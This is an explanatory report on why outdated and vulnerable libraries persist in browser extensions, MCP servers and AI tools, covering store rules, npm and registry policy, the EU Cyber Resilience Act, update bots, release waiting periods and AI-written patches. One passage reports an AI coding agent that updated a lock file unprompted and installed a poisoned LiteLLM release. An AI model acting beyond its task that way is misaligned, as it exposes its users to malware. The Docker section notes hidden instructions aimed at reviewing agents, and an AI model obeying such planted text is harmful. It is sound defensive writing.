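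Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) reported that over 85% of "actively maintained" extensions used Manifest V3. Developers replying to Dunk's *PSA* (2024), the announcement on Google's extension forum, asked how Google defined "actively maintained". One cited a tracking site on which 45% of the store still used V2. If both figures are right, Google left out at least a third of the store, including more than three-quarters of the V2 extensions. Google later raised its figure to 93%, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Chrome is disabling one of the world’s biggest ad blockers*, but it still leaves out neglected extensions, where old libraries last longest.

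Some developers gave their reasons to Polčák and colleagues, who wrote to about 2,700 addresses and received 33 usable replies. Estimates of the work ranged from a few hours to a year. Developers who migrated gained little, and one said, "We are running to stay in place." Another expected the migration to take days but paused it after losing faith in Google's deadlines. A third planned to do nothing until Firefox required the change and was prepared to lose all Chrome users.

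Few extensions migrated from Manifest V2 to keep their Featured badge. Of the 19 extensions that Polčák and colleagues tracked through the deadlines, seven still used V2 and had the badge in late May 2024. One migrated in time to keep it. The other six lost it and were still on V2 seven weeks later, three of them because their developers had never planned to migrate. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to expect badges to do much about old libraries.

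### What switching an extension off achieves

When Chrome switches off an extension, the extension can no longer expose its user, so the vulnerability's lifetime ends even if the developer never responds. Announcements and badges did not end vulnerabilities in abandoned extensions. But Google chose which extensions to switch off by manifest version, so Chrome switched off V2 extensions with up-to-date libraries while V3 extensions with old copies of jQuery kept running.

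Migration required developers to publish a new package, which gave them a chance to replace old libraries. Nobody appears to have repeated the library scan of the whole store since the phase-out, so the number who did is unknown. It may be small, because the 2023 scan suggested that developers seldom replaced old libraries when they published updates.

V3 may make some libraries harder to update. Under V2, an extension could load code from an outside server, and whoever ran the server could replace the code without a new release of the extension. V3 requires all code to be in the package. This closes a route that attackers used and lets the store review everything an extension runs, but every library fix now has to wait for the extension's developer to release it.

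The harm to users is clearest with the ad blocker uBlock Origin, whose developers did not move its full version to V3. It had over 30 million users when Chrome began disabling it, according to Windows Central's *Google might have deleted uBlock Origin from the Web Store*, and at least 14 million in June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Chrome’s ad-blocker phaseout gives advertisers more visibility* (2026). The second figure may overstate how many people could still use it, because the store also counts disabled copies in browsers that check for updates. Its developers offer a reduced V3 version, uBlock Origin Lite, which filters less thoroughly. Users who depended on the missing features lost a working tool that had no known vulnerability.

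### What happens to copies after removal

Removing an extension from the store stops new installations, but existing copies can keep running. Copies of the 68 vulnerable extensions that had left the store by February 2023 may have done so. Google removed V2 extensions from its store on 31 August 2026, more than a year after Chrome had switched them off, so the removal changed little for people with a current version of Chrome. It mattered more to others who used the store. CyberInsider (2026) reports that uBlock Origin's developers announced version 1.74 the week before as the last stable release they expected to reach the store, so the store was still delivering updates until then. Copies on Chrome 138 or earlier stay installed and work, but their developers can no longer send security fixes through the store, as Payne (2026) points out in *Manifest V2 is officially dead*. Anyone who uninstalls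 one can't reinstall it from the store.

People using other browsers based on the same code as Chrome can also install extensions from Google's store. Microsoft (2026) planned to finish switching V2 off for Edge's ordinary users by the end of 2026, and for companies in early 2027. An Edge user with a V2 extension from Google's store could keep running it for several months after Google stopped updating it. If a flaw were disclosed in one of the extension's libraries during that time, it would stay in place even if the developer wanted to fix it. Google had allowed updates until Chrome no longer ran V2 extensions. To prevent this gap, a store that serves several browsers would need to allow updates until none of them ran the extensions.

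### Rule-breaking extensions that come back

A store can also reject an extension before publication if its reviewers recognise the problem. In *Did I Vet You Before?*, Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024) tested how well Google's reviewers recognise what they have already rejected. They collected 366,617 extensions between March 2020 and March 2024, along with Google's labels for those it took down. They recorded each extension's manifest and the browser functions its code called, which they identified by reading the code and running it in a sandbox. They then grouped extensions with similar behaviour.

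The method found 17,021 extensions still in the store that probably broke the store's rules, and 86% of these were identical or extremely similar to ones Google had already removed. Another 11% came from publishers with earlier violations, although Google's policy is to suspend publishers who break the rules repeatedly. When Google did remove such extensions, it usually took months or years.

Most of these extensions were not dangerous. In the largest groups, 83% only replaced the new tab page. Similarity is also imperfect evidence, because an honest extension resembles malware once an attacker copies it. Moreno and colleagues checked 180 of the suspected extensions by hand and reported them to Google. These included 23 empty extensions published from Google's own corporate accounts, and those 23 disappeared soon after the report.

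Google's share of the removals is less clear. Moreno and colleagues attribute 79% of the removals they saw to Google, but Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of a larger and later set. The two teams may have obtained or interpreted the labels differently. If the 79% figure is right, Google removes many extensions but still misses the copies.

An outdated library should be easier to recognise than a copied extension because the library's file or version number identifies it, and Retire.js already automates this check. Google could run a similar check on every submission, but it would reach only developers who submit something. Between a fifth and a third of the extensions flagged in 2023 had been updated since the start of 2022, so a check introduced then would have missed most of them. Rejecting packages outright could also delay other repairs, for example when a developer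 wants to publish an urgent fix but hasn't yet adapted the extension to a new version of jQuery.

Faster review might work better for developers who avoid updates because of the review process. Google already approves some updates within minutes if they change only certain lists of blocking rules. It could do the same when the only change is a library file that exactly matches the library's official release. Google has not announced such a plan, and developers would still have to test their extensions.

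### Powers over npm packages and MCP servers

Google could switch off Manifest V2 extensions because it owns both the store and the browser. Control over most AI tools is divided. A typical MCP server is listed in the official registry, distributed through npm, and started by another company's AI application.

On npm, a package's owner can mark it as deprecated, which adds a warning that agents have been seen to ignore. Deleting a package is harder. In 2016 a developer deleted left-pad, an eleven-line package that thousands of projects needed, and their builds failed until npm restored it. npm then restricted deletion. Under its unpublishing policy, an owner can delete a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The popular archived MCP servers have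 far too many downloads to qualify. npm's staff can remove malicious packages, but abandoned packages with flaws don't count as malicious.

The official MCP registry lists servers without hosting their code, and can mark a version as active, deprecated or deleted. The moderation policy its maintainers published for its 2025 preview reserved removal for illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all. It explicitly left servers with security vulnerabilities in the registry, because the maintainers thought catalogues built on top of it should do the filtering. Deleting an entry has no effect on a server that a user has already configured, because npx fetches the package from npm without consulting the registry.

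Reviewing each entry once would not be enough, because half of the servers in Kraishan's census that ever changed their description, package or address had done so by the end of the day they were first published. The registry also doesn't record which tools each server offers. Kraishan recommends recording them with every version, asking users for fresh consent when a server moves to another host, and giving AI applications a list of changes that they can show to users. These measures would not repair an old library, but applications could also use the list to tell users that a version has a known flaw.

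MCP has also replaced one of its formats, SSE, an early method for communicating with remote servers. Kraishan's scanner reported serious weaknesses in 136 of the 308 servers (44%) that still declared SSE, compared with 12% of those using the replacement. These figures include false alarms. Kraishan takes SSE as a sign of older, less maintained code, which suggests that a deadline for dropping it would mostly affect neglected servers. The registry's maintainers could refuse new entries that use SSE, as Google did with V2, but only the makers of AI applications could stop their applications from connecting to existing SSE servers.

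### Reviewed catalogues and connector directories

Docker reviews the MCP servers in its own catalogue. Every night, an automated process checks each server's source repository for new commits and proposes an update when it finds one. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then examine the changes. A critical finding blocks the update, less serious ones produce a warning, and a person makes the final decision. Code under review can contain hidden instructions to the agents, so Docker runs the agents in containers without direct internet access or passwords and doesn't let them alter the code.

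By December 2025, the agents had found several logic errors with security consequences and nothing malicious. Docker intended to approve most updates automatically once it had tuned the criteria. Maintainers' fixes could then reach published images quickly, though Docker has given no figures for how long this takes. The process starts with a new commit to the server's repository, so the nightly check will not trigger an update when an abandoned server needs a newer library. Docker would have to rebuild such images with updated libraries on its own initiative.

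Skill marketplaces have less control. SkillsMP, for example, lists skills whose files are in other people's GitHub repositories, so removing an entry does not change the repository or any copied folders.

Application makers come closest to Google's position. Anthropic and OpenAI both review connectors, mostly remote MCP servers, for directories inside their own chat applications. Each company controls both the listing and the program that connects to the server, so it could cut off a dangerous server for all its users at once. But neither can see which libraries a remote server is running, and the operator can change the server's code after the review. The companies also have a commercial reason to keep popular connectors available. Their directories don't cover servers that developers add to configuration files themselves.

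### The Cyber Resilience Act

None of these companies has to make anyone repair an old library, but in the European Union the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) creates a legal duty to repair them. The act covers "products with digital elements", including standalone software, and places most duties on the manufacturer. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Under the act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of the others on 11 December 2027.

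Several of the duties address delays that appear throughout the extension stores and AI tools:

- Manufacturers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must check the third-party components they include, open-source ones among them.
- They must keep an inventory covering at least the product's top-level dependencies.
- They must repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates free of charge. Where technically feasible, these must be separate from updates that add features.
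- They must do this for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.
- When they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix they have written.

The duty to pass flaws on to a component's maintainer would have helped with Readability.js. The researcher who found that flaw had to take it from Joplin to Mozilla personally, whereas a manufacturer in Joplin's position would have to report it to Mozilla. Separate security updates would help developers who postpone a fix because it comes with other changes, as it did in Readability 0.6.0. The inventory rule is weaker because the list can stop at the top level. For the Fetch server, such a list would include ReadabiliPy but could leave out the copy of Readability.js inside it. The phrase "without delay" sets no number of days, so regulators and courts will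 have to decide how long is too long.

The reporting duty is narrower than the duty to repair. A manufacturer who learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform users, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. This rule targets exploited flaws such as Langflow's, if the affected product is within the act. Most old copies of jQuery would never trigger a report, because nobody knows of an attack that uses them.

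### Software outside the act

Many of the tools with the longest-lived flaws are partly or wholly exempt. The act does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project are not responsible for the product. An author who gives away an extension or MCP server as a hobby therefore has no duty under the act to update it. An author can lose this exemption by, for instance, charging for the software or using it to make money from another service.

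An "open-source software steward" is an organisation, typically a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but is not its manufacturer. Stewards must have a security policy that covers handling vulnerabilities, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. They have no general duty to repair every flaw and cannot be fined under the act. Manufacturers who break the main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

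| Tool | Likely position under the act |
|---|---|
| Extension that a company offers to support its paid service | Full duties |
| Free extension or MCP server by an unpaid author | Outside |
| Open-source library that a foundation supports | Lighter duties for the foundation |
| Paid application that includes any of these | Full duties for the application's maker, including checks on its components |
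| Remote MCP server that another company runs as a service | Usually outside, unless the manufacturer of a covered product is responsible for it and the product needs it to work |
| Skill that contains only written instructions | Unclear, because the act defines software as computer code |

For products that reached the market before 11 December 2027, most of the act's duties apply only if the manufacturer substantially modifies the product after that date, although the reporting duty applies regardless. A commercial extension published in 2019 and never updated could therefore stay as it is. People who install software for their own use are not manufacturers, so the act does not require an operator running an old version of Ollama to upgrade it.

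Some small developers may respond to the new duties by withdrawing their software from Europe. When Google required a new format, four of the projects that answered Polčák and colleagues chose to continue only on Firefox, and another planned to close.

The act could also give companies a reason to repair abandoned components. A company that builds an archived MCP server into a paid product becomes responsible for its flaws and can be fined if it doesn't fix them. The company must share its fix with the maintainer, but if the maintainer has left, there may be nobody to publish it, in which case people who install the original package from npm will keep getting the vulnerable version.

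## Update bots, waiting periods and AI-written patches

Store rules and laws can require a maintainer to replace an old library, but somebody still has to notice the new version, test it and publish a release. Update bots automate the first of these steps, and the best known are GitHub's Dependabot and Mend's Renovate. A bot reads the project's manifest and lock file, checks the registry for newer versions and opens a pull request that raises the version number. The project's automated tests then run, if it has any, and a maintainer merges the change, rejects it or leaves it open.

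Dependabot proposes security updates only when an advisory covers a version the project uses. It also offers version updates, which propose new releases whatever they contain, but the maintainer has to turn these on in a configuration file.

A bot can only update libraries that are listed in a file. Joplin's clipper keeps Readability.js among its own scripts, where a bot that reads manifests would probably miss it, and few skills have a manifest. GitHub makes archived repositories read-only, so a bot can't open a pull request there. Merging a bot's pull request completes only the adoption step, so an extension's users still have to wait for its next release.

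### Update bots and the patch lag

Older studies found that bots helped, although maintainers ignored many of their proposals. In 2017 research by Mirhosseini and Parnin, projects that received automated pull requests updated their libraries 1.6 times as often as others but merged only about a third of the requests, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026). *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, cites a 2021 study of Dependabot's security updates in which projects accepted 65% of the updates and 3% broke the build.

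The best recent evidence comes from Java. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 flaws in Java libraries to the projects that used those libraries. For the 1,677 cases where they could date a project's move to a fixed release, they checked which Dependabot features the project appeared to be using at the time.

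| Dependabot feature in use | Cases | Median days from fixed release to adoption | Took more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None visible | 993 | 110.6 | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 | 31.0% |

Version updates probably did best because they don't depend on an advisory. For about 82% of the flaws with a full set of dates, the fixed release came out before the flaw appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. A security update has to wait for an advisory, but a version update can propose the release before then, even if nobody knows that it contains a fix. Readability 0.6.0, for example, came out 23 days before the advisory for the flaw it fixed. Of 171 pull requests and issues that the researchers read, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability.

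Most of the delay came before anybody proposed the change. In the two most common patterns, projects took a median of 105 and 57.5 days after disclosure to open a pull request or issue, then a median of zero and six days to adopt the fix. Bots can do the proposing. In the sample the researchers read, projects adopted updates proposed by bots a median of nine days after the fixed release, compared with 89 days for updates proposed by developers.

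This was not a controlled experiment, and projects that switch on version updates may be more careful anyway. The 1,677 cases are only 3.8% of the 44,450 combinations of flaw and project, and they include only fixes that a project eventually adopted, so pull requests that nobody merged don't appear. The 11-day median for language-model projects had the same weakness. Some of the included requests had waited a long time. In 30 cases, the project had a pull request or issue open a median of 74 days before the flaw became public and adopted the fix a median of 45 days after.

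Few projects use the faster setting. In the Java study, 78.2% of the projects had used Dependabot at some point, but version updates were on in only 8.5% of the cases. Tanaka and colleagues found a Dependabot configuration file in 1,529 of 9,165 popular GitHub repositories (17%), although some of the others may use Renovate. Maintainers may be avoiding the extra work. In the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka's team studied in detail, Dependabot opened 95,516 requests for version updates in ten months, an average of 65 per repository. A few very busy projects may account for many of these, but even one or two requests a week is a lot for someone who maintains an MCP server as a hobby. Maintainers can save this work by letting tools merge the requests automatically, but that removes the last person who might notice a bad release.

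### How quickly a poisoned release spreads

A bot or launcher that takes the newest version will install an attacker's release just as it would a fix. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which exposed programs on both the current and the older series. StepSecurity reports that each release pulled in a fake dependency that installed a remote-control program and then erased its traces. The company's monitoring software recorded the malware contacting its operator during an automated build of Backstage, an open-source project. npm removed the releases after about four hours.

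PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs one interface to many language models. Attackers obtained a publishing token through a compromised security scanner called Trivy and uploaded poisoned releases that collected login credentials. The first report arrived after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, blocked the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after their upload. By then people and automated systems had downloaded them over 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been some 258,000 in that time, so nearly half fetched the newest version instead of a pinned one.

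Lock files protected the others until somebody updated them. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes an AI coding agent that updated the lock file of a machine-learning experiment on its own, which installed the poisoned LiteLLM. The company's monitoring didn't cover the experiment, and staff noticed only because the computer was unusually busy. Zorz reports that in June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm on PyPI attacked MCP-themed packages and looked for the keys of AI coding assistants.

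The risk depends on how often a tool re-resolves its versions. On Corelight's workstation, uvx rebuilt one server's environment about every two days. If the rebuilds happened at random, the chance of one falling within a four-hour window would be about 8% (4/48). A build system that resolves versions every hour would certainly fetch the poisoned release if its version ranges allowed it.

### Waiting periods in npm, pnpm, uv and the bots

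A waiting period keeps a tool from installing a release until it has been public for a set time, so that researchers, scanners and other users can find malicious releases first. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm, added waiting periods in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026.

| Tool | Waiting period | How security fixes get through |
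|---|---|---|
| npm | The user sets a number of days | The user lists exempt packages |
| pnpm 11 and later | One day by default | The user lists exempt packages |
| uv | The user sets a duration | The user overrides it for a package |
| pip | The user sets a duration | The user overrides it for an installation |
| Dependabot version updates | Three days by default since July 2026 | Security updates open immediately |
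| Renovate | Three days for npm packages in its recommended settings | Security updates skip the wait |

Defaults have probably done more than individual choices to spread waiting periods. By the end of April 2026, only 135 of the 1,462 repositories that Tanaka and colleagues studied (9%) had set a waiting period in Dependabot, and most of the settings were for seven days. Ten weeks later, GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for everyone who hadn't chosen another.

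pnpm's default is weaker than it looks, because pnpm will install a newer release if no older one meets the request. A wait that the user sets explicitly is strict. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, now delays automatic updates of its extensions, but by only two hours, which would have run out before the registries withdrew either axios or LiteLLM.

### How long to wait

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. A strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of those releases (88%). *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a personal blog post on daniakash.pages.dev, lists 21 well-known incidents and concludes that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11. Based on the durations it gives, one day would have stopped at least six of those 11, and three days at least eight.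 The other ten include attacks that lasted weeks or months and several that did not involve package registries.

Registries usually act quickly once they know about malware. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of that year's reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. These times are counted from the report, so they leave out the period before anyone noticed the malware.

Waiting also delays fixes. Suppose a tool's libraries publish r security releases a year and a waiting period of d days delays them all. It then adds up to r × d days of exposure a year. Let p be the yearly chance of installing a poisoned release without waiting, F(d) the share of poisoned releases that registries remove within d days, and e the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw that the user has not yet fixed. If both kinds of attack do equal harm, waiting is worthwhile when

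p × F(d) > r × d × e

Suppose there are six security releases a year and a 1% yearly chance that one is poisoned. A one-day wait then avoids a risk of about 0.88% and adds at most six days of exposure, so it lowers overall risk if e is below 0.15% a day. Extending the wait to seven days avoids at most another 0.12% and adds up to 36 more days of exposure, so the extension lowers overall risk only if e is below about 0.003% a day. The release count and the 1% chance are invented, but they don't affect the ratio between the two thresholds. By Santos-Grueiro's figures, the first day of waiting avoids at least 40 times as much risk as the average day after it.

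A typical library flaw is less dangerous than a poisoned release, which can run as soon as it is installed. Zhou and colleagues confirmed only nine of 113 library alerts as exploitable, so e is probably small for most flaws. But some flaws need urgent fixes. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that entered CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of their CVE record. Every year since 2022, the median gap between the record and the catalogue entry has been two to five days, and about a quarter or more of the flaws were in the catalogue by the day of the record. A three-day wait could leave software exposed to attacks on these flaws, so it makes sense to exempt security fixes.

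Dependabot's security updates ignore its own waiting period and switch off any wait the project has set in pnpm or Yarn. But this exemption depends on an advisory, so a fix released without one waits like any other release. The delay does little harm if the flaw is still secret, but some if the details are already public.

uv and pip apply the wait to every release until the user overrides it. A user-wide setting in uv should also cover uvx, which is part of the same program, so MCP servers started that way would get their library fixes a few days late. That is a small delay compared with the months or years that old libraries last in extensions. Hex, the package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if the installed version has an advisory. The same rule in npm and uv would help people who run MCP servers and never look at advisories.

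### Attacks that waiting doesn't stop

If everyone waits to install new releases, fewer people will be able to notice an attack. Thirteen users reported the poisoned LiteLLM, and some of them may have found it because they had installed it. In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub expects maintainers, researchers and automated scanners to find malicious releases during the wait. PyPI's response to an attack on another package, telnyx, partly supports this. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but only after 3 hours 42 minutes.

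The removal times also cover only attacks that somebody has found. Counting undiscovered attacks would lengthen the average. Popular packages attract most of the scrutiny. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a skill's script requested a harmless package without naming a version. The package's owner could later publish a malicious release, and the script would fetch it without any change to the skill. A three-day wait would help only if somebody examined that obscure package in that time.

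pnpm has another defence, which can block genuine fixes. Users can tell it to refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier one, for example if the project's automated system published the earlier release and a person uploaded the new one by hand. Santos-Grueiro tested this on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages. It stopped 16 installations, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1, a security fix that maintainers had added by hand to an older series. In the sample of projects that use the policy, 994 had made an exception for that release. The attackers could have evaded the check for 15 of the 17 malicious releases that it flagged.

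### Faster discovery and unchanged repair times

AI agents can now find large numbers of flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the 39,638 in the same period of 2025. Repairs have not become noticeably faster. In the same team's sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software vendors, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that is based on only 28 fixed cases.

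These medians may reflect deadlines more than the difficulty of repair. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days, and a vendor with many flaws to repair has little reason to finish one within 30 days. The sample consists of vendors' products, so it is weak evidence about developers of small MCP servers. The medians also exclude unfixed flaws.

Reports sent to outside maintainers in large numbers mostly stay open.

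| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, through the bug-reporting site HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The shares for Anthropic and for Patch the Planet, which the security company Trail of Bits runs, date from November 2026. They will rise, because some of the reports were probably only weeks old. The programmes also chose different projects and kinds of flaw. Low shares are not new, however. Syzbot, an automated tester of the Linux kernel that predates these AI systems, had only 26% of its reports fixed within 90 days.

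The most likely explanation is that repair was held up by the work that follows finding a flaw, rather than by finding it. A maintainer has to confirm that the report is real, work out a change that doesn't break anything, test it and publish it. An agent that finds ten times as many flaws adds to all of this work. If the rate of reports doubles and each flaw takes as long to fix as before, the number awaiting repair eventually doubles, because it equals the rate of reports multiplied by the average time to fix.

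The delay is shorter where the organisation that owns the code has enough staff to act. In 2026, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix problems reported by outsiders, but only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. Three large vendors also shipped many times more fixes after they scanned their own code.

### Patches written by AI

AI can also write the repairs, and maintainers have accepted some of them. Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. Maintainers merged all the fixes that the PortGPT agent had adapted for older versions of the Linux kernel. They also merged 69% of the patches from the Patch the Planet programme, while only 24% of the flaws it reported have a fix. The difference may be because the programme wrote patches for the easier cases,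 but a tested patch also saves the maintainer much of the work. OpenAI says its partners had to undo only 0.53% of the fixes from Defense Factory, its repair service for selected organisations.

Ma and colleagues tested five repair agents with four models each, and the agents' success rate was 10.8% lower on flaws that involve a language model than on conventional ones. In 16 of the 20 combinations, the agent failed on every flaw in at least one category. One of the hardest categories, with only seven cases, was flaws in which a model chooses a tool and fills in its values, as in the Markdownify MCP server. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the functional ones, so they either broke the program or left the attack working. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, may do better.

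The fix for a vulnerable library usually already exists, but someone has to install the new version and adapt the program to it. Adapting the fix to an older version instead, as PortGPT does, could help programs that can't accept the new release. For example, an npm program that requests "^0.5.0" of Readability could have received a version 0.5.1 containing only the security fix, without any action by the program's maintainer. But Mozilla or somebody with its permission would have had to publish it, and some users' pnpm settings might have blocked it, as they blocked semver 6.3.1.

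Abandoned tools lack someone to publish a fix. An agent could repair the archived Puppeteer MCP server in a copy of its source code (a fork), but only an account with publishing rights can release the fix under the old npm name. A developer could run the repaired copy privately, and since the median MCP server has 925 lines, an agent might make the repair with little work. The developer would then have to maintain the copy, and no later fix from anyone else would reach it automatically.

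Distributors can sometimes patch software that its owner has abandoned. Docker, for example, could add a reviewed patch to its own image of an abandoned MCP server. Everyone who downloaded the new image would get the fix, but people who start the same server through npx would not.

### Adoption, funding and fewer libraries

If the registry transferred the package to a new maintainer, that person could publish the fix for everyone. PyPI lets people take over the names of unmaintained packages under a policy called PEP 541. *CHASE* (2026), which presents a malware detector, lists such takeovers as a risk because the new owner can send an update to everybody who still uses the package. The worst known case of a bad handover is XZ Utils, a compression tool used in Linux. An attacker spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust and then planted a backdoor. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025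 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* names the handover of control as the root cause. A waiting period would have done little to stop such a patient attacker. Transferring packages to organisations that users already know, and notifying existing users, would be safer than transferring them to whoever asks.

Paying the existing maintainer avoids the change of control. Fiedler, in *The Python Package Index has Completed its Second Audit*, writes that a paid position let him concentrate on fixing the audit's findings quickly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the audit, and the Alpha-Omega project supported his post. This is one person's account of an important registry, with no comparison. Funders are also unlikely to pay for tens of thousands of small MCP servers. Money probably does the most good in libraries that many tools share, where one repair can reach all of them. Lbath and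 colleagues advise funders to pay for reviews, patches and fixes for older versions before paying to find more vulnerabilities, but nobody has tested that advice.

Using fewer libraries reduces the number of repairs needed. If a developer removes half of a tool's libraries and the remaining ones are no more prone to flaws, the tool acquires vulnerable dependencies half as often. This benefit continues after the developer stops maintaining the tool. Some evidence comes from larger programs. Researchers who removed unneeded parts of the Linux kernel reduced the code open to attack by 50% to 85%, and one AI company used a language model to remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Small tools may benefit less, because a single framework such as the MCP development kit can bring in most of their libraries.

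Removing a dependency works only if developers also remove the function it provided. If they copy the library's code into their own, the scanner lists fewer dependencies but the flaw may remain, as it did when SGLang and Modular's Max Server reused unsafe code from vLLM. AI coding agents make it easier to replace a large library with a small amount of new code, but no advisories will cover flaws in that code, so the developer will have to find and fix them alone.
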